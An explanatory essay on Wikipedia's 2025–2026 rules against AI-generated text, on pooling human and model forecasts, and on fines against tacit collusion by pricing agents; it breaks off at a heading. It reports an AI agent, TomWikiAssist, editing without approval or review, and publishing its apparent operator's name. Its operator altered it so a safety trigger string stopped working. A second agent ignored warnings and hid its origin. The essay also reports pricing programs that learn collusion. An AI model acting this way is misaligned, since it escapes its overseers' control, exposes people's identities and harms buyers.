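In December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, an editor used it to draft an article called "Artwork title". Another editor tried it on a different subject and got a decent overview with invented citations. In 2023 the community considered a ban on the tools too harsh, because they helped some editors work faster.

Checking a plausible article takes much longer than reverting an obscenity. Suppose a model can write an article with 15 citations in about a minute, and a reviewer needs four minutes to find each source and compare it with the text. Checking the article then takes an hour. If 200 volunteers each gave an hour a day to this work, a single program could write as many articles in 3 hours and 20 minutes as they could check in a day. These times are invented, but The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports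 that about 200 volunteers belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, the group that looks for AI-generated text on the English edition.

Before language models, inventing a well-formatted Wikipedia article with 15 references took an evening. Few people bothered, so reviewers had few such articles to catch. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Most of this contract didn't need enforcing when writing an article took effort anyway.

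Editors can still undo a bad edit in two clicks, but most of the time spent handling one now goes to deciding whether it is bad, and the edit history doesn't help them decide.

The amount of machine-written text on Wikipedia is hard to estimate. Researchers at Princeton ran detection software on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 and flagged about 5% of them. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so perhaps one of those five percentage points consists of false positives. Some of the flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests, while others covered innocuous subjects and were probably written with only some use of a language model.

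### Rules that make checking cheaper

In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule, criterion G15, that lets an administrator delete an article at once if its text shows that nobody reviewed the language model's output. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the signs include leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", references to papers that don't exist, and irrelevant references, such as beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

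The rule relies on these signs because they are quick to spot. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reasoned that if people can generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly. But the rule misses the more worrying case of an article whose sources are real but don't support its claims. The Wiki Education Foundation, which trains new editors, warned in January 2026 that generated text often has this problem.

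Wikipedia then adopted the first version of a short guideline on writing articles with large language models, which Willison (2025) dates to November 24. It barred only new articles generated from scratch, so editors could still add generated paragraphs to existing articles. In *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, the editor Ilyas Lebleu recalls that a broader proposal then failed, although the discussion showed a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit.

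### An agent that edited without approval

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, many of them about AI safety. The blog post *TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, reports that the human patrollers who review every new article recognised the account's style as a language model's and flagged it on March 6. The account then said it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act by itself.

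An administrator blocked the account because it had no bot approval. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) summarises the agent's defence as the claim that an AI agent is more than a bot and so falls outside the bot policy. It adds that a person had probably set the whole thing up. In *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair. The post also says, though nobody has verified this, that the operator set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and nobody reviewed the edits before they went live.

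The bot policy assumes that a person knows what the program will do and can answer for it. By this account, the operator in this case learned about the edits when everyone else did. The agent also published what it said was the operator's full name. Editors were unsure how to proceed, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' identities and nobody could tell whether the name was right.

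One editor tried to stop the agent with a string of characters meant to trigger the safety features of Claude models. According to The Wikipedian, the account stopped posting after the first attempt. On the second attempt, days later, the string had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint about the editor's conduct. The editor then found signs in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the agent between the two attempts. The block worked without the operator's cooperation. Administrators later stopped the account from posting even on its own discussion page.

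The case did little damage to the encyclopedia, but it showed that the older rules can miss an agent that edits at a human pace, because Wikipedia's concern about "bot-like editing" is mostly about speed and volume. Editors also blocked a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which they had reported on March 19. It had changed a range of articles, ignored warnings and hidden its origin behind home internet addresses.

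### The ban of March 2026

On March 20 the Wikipedia community replaced its short guideline on using large language models to write articles with a much broader one. The new guideline bans using the models to generate or rewrite article content, on the ground that such text often violates the site's core policies. It allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

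The limits of the first exception are unclear. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quoted the word "refinements" on March 23, while Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted "basic copyedits" on March 27. Refining a sentence can easily mean rewriting it, which the rule forbids.

Reports disagree about the vote. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives 40 to 2 and credits the news site 404 Media, which had corresponded with Lebleu, the guideline's proposer. Freiberger (2026), in *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban*, gives 44 to 2 but names no source, so 40 to 2 is better supported. Adair counts "more than 40 editors" in the discussion, which fits either figure. The difference matters little, because Wikipedia settles such questions by weighing the arguments as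 well as the numbers, and support was overwhelming by either count.

### Removal without review

The ban specified what editors should remove, but they still had to review a prolific offender's edits one at a time. By mid-2026, Wikipedia also had a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets editors revert a whole series of contributions without reviewing each one, subject to three conditions.

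1. The person who added the text has a block for AI use, has become inactive, or admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up. Failing these, editors can agree on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

2. If the person has an active block, they have had time to appeal (usually about a week), and no appeal or discussion is under way.

3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, other edits that were very likely AI-generated.

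Articles that the person wrote more or less alone go through a special deletion process. An editor puts a notice on the page, and if nobody removes it within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the article meets the conditions and deletes it. Edits made before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, are very unlikely to qualify.

Anyone can reverse a removal, but only if they take responsibility for the text by checking it and its sources closely and rewriting it where necessary. People who repeatedly restore bad text risk sanctions.

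This moves the work of checking to whoever wants to keep the text. The three rules against generated text all save reviewers time by letting them check whether the page has leftover chatbot phrases, whether a model wrote the text, or whether the edit fits one person's pattern, instead of whether each claim is true. Each of these checks will sometimes lead them to reject accurate text.

The guideline protects active editors better than inactive ones. An editor counts as inactive after making no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days, so someone who takes a month off could return to find a series of their contributions removed. The third condition and the public discussion give some protection, but a human author who was wrongly suspected still has to recheck all of the removed work to get it back.

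### Is a near-total ban the right rule?

Supporters of the ban make a good practical argument that reviewers were running out of time. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu describes editors as "overwhelmed" by reports about language models. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a scale that no human editor could match. A simple rule also reduces argument, and Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, praised the ban to Adair for being clear.

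Correlated errors are another reason for the ban. If a few models write much of the encyclopedia, the same errors can appear on many pages. Because developers also train models on Wikipedia, later models could repeat those errors and seem to confirm them.

Opponents point out that the ban depends on how a text was produced, not on its quality. An editor who uses a model's draft breaks the rule even after checking every sentence, while one who invents things without a model breaks only the older rules. The Decoder reports that when German Wikipedia adopted its own ban, some opponents said it left the encyclopedia "stuck in the past". The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, sees a role for AI in helping authors do research, find errors and fight vandalism. The English guideline doesn't rule out these uses, since it covers only the text of articles.

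The ban also gives operators who want their agents to keep editing a reason to hide them. TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was after patrollers challenged it, which made it easy to block. An approval process for AI writers might encourage more disclosure, but someone would still have to check what they wrote. On balance, the ban seems reasonable while checking text takes so much more work than writing it. The case for the ban would be much weaker if software could reliably confirm that a source supports a sentence.

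Enforcing the rules is the harder part. Patrollers caught both known agents, but nobody knows how many they missed. One participant in the editors' discussion of AI agents was willing to bet that anyone there could run one undetected. Software helps catch careless users. A filter has logged possible AI-generated text since December 2025, and since September 2026 the site has warned people who paste text containing hidden chatbot traces. Retyping the text or removing the traces would avoid the warning.

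The other risk is that editors are falsely accused of using a language model. The guideline warns that some people write like language models, and it requires more evidence than style before sanctions. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused over an article they had largely written themselves, and that two complaints were unsuccessful. This is one person's account. ClueBot NG's operators can set and measure its false-positive rate using edits that people have labelled, but editors who judge whether a model wrote a paragraph rarely find out whether they were right.

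## Pooling forecasts and diagnoses from people and models

A pool combines the judgments of people, models or both into one probability or diagnosis. Its only aim is accuracy, whereas the bridging algorithm of Community Notes favors notes approved by people on different sides of a divide. Forecasters, unlike Wikipedia's patrollers, find out whether they were right, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Whoever runs a forecasting pool can therefore reward people and rank programs by accuracy.

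Pools can still fail. Members may have reasons to say something other than what they believe, and they may all make the same mistake.

### Scores that reward honesty

The most common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

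Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely.

| Stated probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no report can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

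Some reasonable-looking scores give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. If the loss were the absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome o, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so they would do better to claim certainty.

Prizes can also distort forecasts, even under a good scoring rule. If only the winner gets paid, a middling forecaster does best by making extreme forecasts and hoping for luck, since coming second pays no more than coming last. The Metaculus Cup, a regular contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, reduces this incentive by sharing its prize money in proportion to points.

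### A market that always quotes a price

A prediction market also rewards honesty, but a trader needs somebody to trade with, and on obscure questions there may be nobody. Robin Hanson's solution, the logarithmic market scoring rule, is a program that always offers to trade, using a sponsor's money. It sets prices with a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

In this formula, y is the number of "yes" shares sold so far and n is the number of "no" shares. A share pays $1 if its side is right. The sponsor picks b, and with a larger b it takes more money to move the price. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). This price lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the market's probability.

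Suppose b is $100 and nobody has traded yet. C is then 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, and the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes the event is 70% likely buys 84.73 "yes" shares, which moves the price to 70 cents and raises C to $120.40. She pays the difference, about $51.08. If the event happens, she gains $33.65, and otherwise she loses the $51.08. She expects to gain 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08 = $8.23.

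If she kept buying until the price reached 90 cents, she would either gain $58.78 or lose $160.94, an expected loss of $7.14. She therefore does best to stop buying when the price matches her actual belief.

The sponsor's loss also can't exceed the starting C, which is b × ln 2, or $69.31 here. This is because the sponsor has taken in the current C minus the starting C and owes $1 for each winning share, and C is always larger than the number of shares on either side. With ten possible answers, the limit would be b × ln 10, or $230.26. The limit makes such markets affordable, but it also restricts how much traders as a group can earn from the sponsor, and few people will do a week's research for a share of $69.

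### Combining the forecasts

Averaging is the simplest way to pool forecasts. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts. This holds in general, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

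Weighting by track record gives better forecasters more influence. If errors are independent, the ideal weight is inversely proportional to the variance of a forecaster's errors, so a forecaster with half the variance of another gets twice the weight. But a record of twenty questions mostly reflects luck, and weights based on it can produce a less accurate forecast than a plain average.

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious, because each member knows only part of the evidence. If five people start from even odds, see five independent pieces of evidence and each arrive at 70%, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is 98.6%. Their average is still 70%. Forecasters therefore often push the pooled probability p toward 0 or 1:

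adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, for example, 70% becomes 84.5%. The right value of a depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps. If all five had read the same article, 70% would already be correct, and raising it would make the pool overconfident.

Bot makers use a closely related method called Platt scaling, which uses past results to set the size of the adjustment and a shift up or down. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It also found that prize-winning bots tended to score higher if they capped their forecasts to stay away from 0 and 1. A bot that misreads one question and answers with 99% confidence can lose a season's gains, so it makes sense to correct for caution on average and still cap extreme forecasts.

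### Correlated errors and copies of one model

Suppose that n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This follows from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². As the number of forecasters grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, but ρ does not change. The table gives the share of a single forecaster's error variance that remains after averaging.

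| Forecasters | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 60.4% | 95.1% |

Ten forecasters with ρ = 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones (1/0.64), and a million of them would be worth less than 1.7.

Many copies of one model are close to the right-hand column. Averaging repeated runs removes the random variation between them, but not the errors and gaps in what the model learned, because every copy shares those. Pushing their average toward 0 or 1 would only make a shared mistake look more certain.

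Pooling different models helps less than expected. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best pool. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

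A person can be that weaker forecaster. Suppose ten copies of a model have errors with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.9, so their average has an error variance of 0.91. A person whose errors have variance 1.5 is less accurate, but if those errors are independent of the model's, the best weighted average puts 38% of the weight on the person and cuts the variance to 0.57. Adding the person no longer improves the forecast once the correlation between their errors and the model average's reaches √(0.91/1.5), or about 0.78.

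Members of a pool can easily lose their independence from one another. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review experiments in which people who saw each other's estimates converged, became less accurate as a group and grew more confident. But discussion can also help. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. A pool can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording each person's estimate before they talk, as Törnberg's journal does with reviews.

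### Early mixed pools

In the late 2010s, before large language models were good enough to take part, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test pools of people and machines. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes one system built for it. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions. The system showed people the predictions of statistical models and then pooled both kinds of forecast, weighting them by skill and recency. It was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled forecasters who saw the machine predictions were more accurate than those who saw only historical data.

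*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses some of the competition's data (1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 questions) to study a way of pooling that takes less human effort. A person and a model answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, with independent errors. The first person and the model agree on the right answer 56% of the time and disagree 38% of the time, in which case a second person decides. The method is therefore right in 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 82.6% of cases and needs 1.38 people per question on average. A majority vote of three people would be right in 78.4%. But if the first person also makes every mistake the model makes, they agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time and nobody checks it. Accuracy then falls to 77%, which is worse than the model alone.

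### Diagnoses from physicians and language models

The best evidence that people and language models make different mistakes comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on each other's cases. The researchers had 40,762 physician responses and gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses.

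They combined the lists in three steps.

1. Software matched every free-text answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer.

2. Each diagnosis got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

3. They multiplied the points by a weight based on past accuracy and added them up. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had answered only a few cases. They set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

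For example, a physician might have a weight of 0.5 and a model a weight of 0.7. The physician lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, and the model lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second. Pneumonia gets 0.5 + 0.7/2 = 0.85 points, the embolism 0.7 and heart failure 0.25. Pneumonia comes first in the pooled list, although the model has the higher weight and ranked the embolism first.

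The pool of all five models did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician still improved every model. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had named it 55% to 65% of the time. When models and physicians were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, while different models often made the same errors.

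This is good evidence for mixed pools, but the gain will probably be smaller in hospitals. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound. The physicians also answered without seeing the models' answers, which kept their errors independent of the models'. A doctor who reads the model's list first may repeat its mistakes. Adding physicians also helped the best model least, so the gain may be smaller with the much stronger models of 2026.

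### Machines catch up with the best human forecasters

By several measures, AI systems now forecast as well as very good human forecasters. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

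The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024 and comparing these with later forecasts requires a statistical adjustment. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, adds that those forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts.

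A system that copies the market price can rank very well yet add nothing to a pool that already includes the price. On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems could see the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11 did worse than the price they received. After a correction for the number of tests, none reliably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

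Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison, in which professional forecasters ("Pros") and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses each team's median forecast. It chooses the ten bots on the bot team by their results on other questions, which guards against picking bots that were merely lucky. A head-to-head score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

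| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in both 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance. The spring result, based on 99 questions, has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be somewhat better. The Pros still did well individually. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

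These tournaments also show that a larger pool can forecast less accurately than a smaller one. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. In the summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding bots helps only as long as the new ones are accurate or make different errors from the others.

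On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. But the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

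### Whether people still add accuracy

People can still improve a forecast when models are just as accurate as they are. If two equally accurate teams have errors with a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts removes 20% of the error variance. In Spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. This suggests that the two teams went wrong on different questions, so pooling their forecasts might well have beaten either team alone.

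Direct tests of mixed pools have produced conflicting results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises two that favour mixing. In one, groups of 2 to 16 members that combined people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models. In the other, a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate, so the models were not using the human information especially well.

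*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in a tournament on the success of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model achieved alone. Every larger pool also did worse than Gemini alone. The comparison favors the single model, because nobody knew in advance which of the twenty models would come first, and someone who has to choose beforehand might still prefer a pool. Still, the result shows that a much weaker member can make an evenly weighted pool less accurate.

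The same can happen to a whole market. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared influenza markets with the disease models submitted to the FluSight forecasting hub, and the market ranked at only the 17th percentile. The best mixture of the market and FluSight's pooled forecast gave the market zero weight. Elsewhere, markets are still hard to beat. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several language models had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better). That study used a plain average, while the systems that now win tournaments also search for evidence and check each other's work.

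People probably still make good machine forecasts a little more accurate, but they help less than they helped the models in the 2025 medical study, and only when they bring something the machines lack. For example, they might know something that isn't online or notice that a bot has misread the question. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that bots still fail to read some web pages, misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. He also describes Preseen's agent working through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could do.

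People may also add less to the pool because they now use the same models that contribute to it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a small study of 26 three-person teams, observed that some participants with access to a model adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own. Their forecasts may be accurate, but pooling them with the model's own forecast counts its answer twice. The later discussion of human limits covers the evidence on people who work with AI advice.

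Combining human and machine judgments doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past. That method may work badly for AI, or the underestimates may all come from one large mistake. In either case, a pooled forecast would have been confidently wrong about a matter central to AI safety.

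### From forecasting to deciding

Hanson has proposed letting markets choose policies, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, traders would bet in one market on what that measure will be if the policy passes, and in a second market on what it will be if the policy fails. The policy would become law if the price were clearly higher in the first market. Traders who bet on the case that didn't happen would get their money back.

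The main objection is that these prices can reflect selection rather than causation. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market that predicts how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the market would then predict a bad economy under the Democrats even if they would improve it.

A numerical example shows how wrong the prices can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession, and a stimulus always adds 10 points to welfare. The government learns whether a recession is coming before traders do, and it passes the stimulus 80% of the time if one is coming and 20% of the time if not.

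| | Recession | No recession | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus passes | 50 | 90 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 |
| Stimulus fails | 40 | 80 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72 |

Traders have priced both cases correctly, yet judging by the prices, the stimulus seems to make the outcome 14 points worse. A government that relied on these prices would reject a policy that helps in every case.

Hanson replies that this happens only when decision-makers know something relevant that traders don't. If traders also knew that a recession was coming, the prices would be 50 and 40, and the stimulus would pass. He therefore suggests letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand so that prices include the latest information, and making a small share of decisions at random. If bets counted only for decisions made at random, the prices in the example would be 70 and 60, which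 gives the true difference of 10.

This answers the objection in principle, but the remedies have drawbacks. Insiders may have reasons to stay silent, and few governments would pass or drop an important law on a coin toss. If coin tosses settle 5% of decisions and only bets on those decisions count, traders get their money back the other 95% of the time and have much less reason to do research. The method seems better suited to an organisation that makes many small, reversible decisions than to a legislature.

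AI forecasters could avoid the refunds, because they can be asked directly what would happen under each policy. But in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A model could also forecast separately for each combination of background conditions, such as recession or no recession, and compare policies within each. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine.

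Most of the answers can't be scored, though, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. Researchers at the institute are addressing this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Results from a game would show whether a model understands the difference between selection and cause, but they would reveal much less about whether it understands an economy.

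### Traders with a stake in the outcome

When a decision depends on a market price, someone may be willing to lose money to move that price. In the market described earlier, suppose the true probability is 50% and a manipulator pushes the price up to 70 cents. The manipulator's expected loss is only $8.72. Any trader who knows the true probability can expect to earn the same $8.72 by pushing the price back to 50 cents, so manipulation should attract traders who will correct it. This works if such traders exist, notice in time and have enough money.

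The evidence for this correction is mixed. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders had an incentive to push prices up, but the others allowed for it and prices were no less accurate. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi later moved prices at random in 817 online prediction markets and could still see the effect 60 days later, although it had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate. During the 2012 American presidential election, one trader on the site Intrade lost almost $4 million in two weeks by betting on Mitt Romney. Nobody has established whether the trader wanted to influence the campaign or just expected Romney to win.

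Markets that choose policies are easier to manipulate because they refund bets on policies that aren't adopted. Someone who wants to stop a policy can push down the price for the case where it passes. If the policy is then rejected, the manipulator's bets are refunded and the manipulation costs nothing. Traders who bet against the manipulator are refunded too, so they have little reason to do so unless they expect to change the decision. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that deciding partly at random restores the incentive to bet honestly, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. Bets on unlikely options must also pay proportionally more, so a policy with a 1% chance would need payouts a hundred times as large.

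AI forecasters that rely on market prices could spread the effects of price manipulation. If someone manipulates a price and ten bots copy it, a pool of those bots will appear to confirm it. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system that forecast American interest rates relied heavily on market-based estimates and did no better than the market. A pool that includes such systems should therefore treat their forecasts and the market price as largely the same evidence.

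A trader can also dispute the outcome instead of trying to move the price. Someone has to decide whether the event occurred, and Astral Codex Ten complains that the small print of market questions is constantly exploited. Scoring rules all treat the recorded outcome as correct, so none of them protects against this.

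## Fines and public rules in markets run by pricing agents

Members of a forecasting pool all want the right answer, but sellers in a market often gain at buyers' expense. Many sellers now use pricing agents, programs that monitor the market and adjust a seller's prices or output to raise its profit. Even when every agent does exactly what its owner wants, buyers can pay more than they would if the sellers competed. Economists call it collusion when sellers hold back from competing, and tacit collusion when they do so without an agreement.

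Competition law has traditionally looked for evidence of an agreement, such as a meeting or an email, but programs that learn to avoid price wars leave none. Another approach is to publish rules about market outcomes and automatically fine firms that break them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on language models that ran simulated firms. The approach greatly reduced collusion, while a written ban without penalties hardly helped. A later experiment on a different task found that a written rule alone can work very well.

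### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road set their prices with programs that check the other station's price every few minutes. When one station cuts its price, the other matches it almost at once, so the cut attracts few extra customers and both stations earn less. A program that learns from its results will make fewer and fewer cuts. Prices can then stay high even though the programs never communicate and nobody told them to keep prices up.

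In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated markets in which programs set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, usually picked the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

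This doesn't happen with every learning method. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work in which programs settle on competitive output, and other work suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from too little experimentation rather than a strategy.

A model named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gives a simple way to calculate what firms gain from collusion. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

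profit = q₁ × (100 − q₁ − q₂)

Firm 1's profit is highest when q₁ = (100 − q₂)/2, where q₁ is its own output and q₂ is firm 2's. If both firms choose their output this way, each produces 33.3 units, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and use it as the benchmark for competition between two firms. If the firms instead act like a single monopolist and split the profit, they produce 25 units each.

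| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Shared monopoly | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Firm 1 breaks ranks | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 1,406 | 938 |

Each firm earns 139 more per round by sharing a monopoly than by competing. Buyers lose 972, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make.

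If the firms met only once, collusion would collapse because firm 1 could earn an extra 156 by producing more. When they meet repeatedly, firm 2 can respond by returning to competition, which reduces firm 1's profit by 139 in every later round. After two such rounds, firm 1 has lost more than it gained. A program can learn, without understanding this reasoning, that expanding its output eventually lowers its profit.

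### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an authority catches colluding firms with probability p and fines each of them F. A colluding firm can then expect to earn 1,250 − pF per round, compared with 1,111 if it competes. Collusion stops paying when

p × F > 1,250 − 1,111 = 139

With a 50% chance of detection, the fine must exceed about 278. With a 10% chance, it must exceed 1,389, which is more than a colluding firm's entire profit for the round.

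Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a more general form of the same condition, pS ≥ Δπ. Δπ is the gain from collusion per round, and S is everything a firm can expect to lose once the authority acts, including profits it misses while suspended.

Slow detection raises the necessary fine. If the authority has a 50% chance of catching the firms but takes five rounds, each firm has gained 694 by then, and the fine must exceed 1,389. Fining honest firms by mistake also raises it. If this happens 10% of the time, colluding adds only 40 percentage points to the risk of a fine, so the fine must exceed 347 instead of 278.

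### Petrol stations and apartment rents

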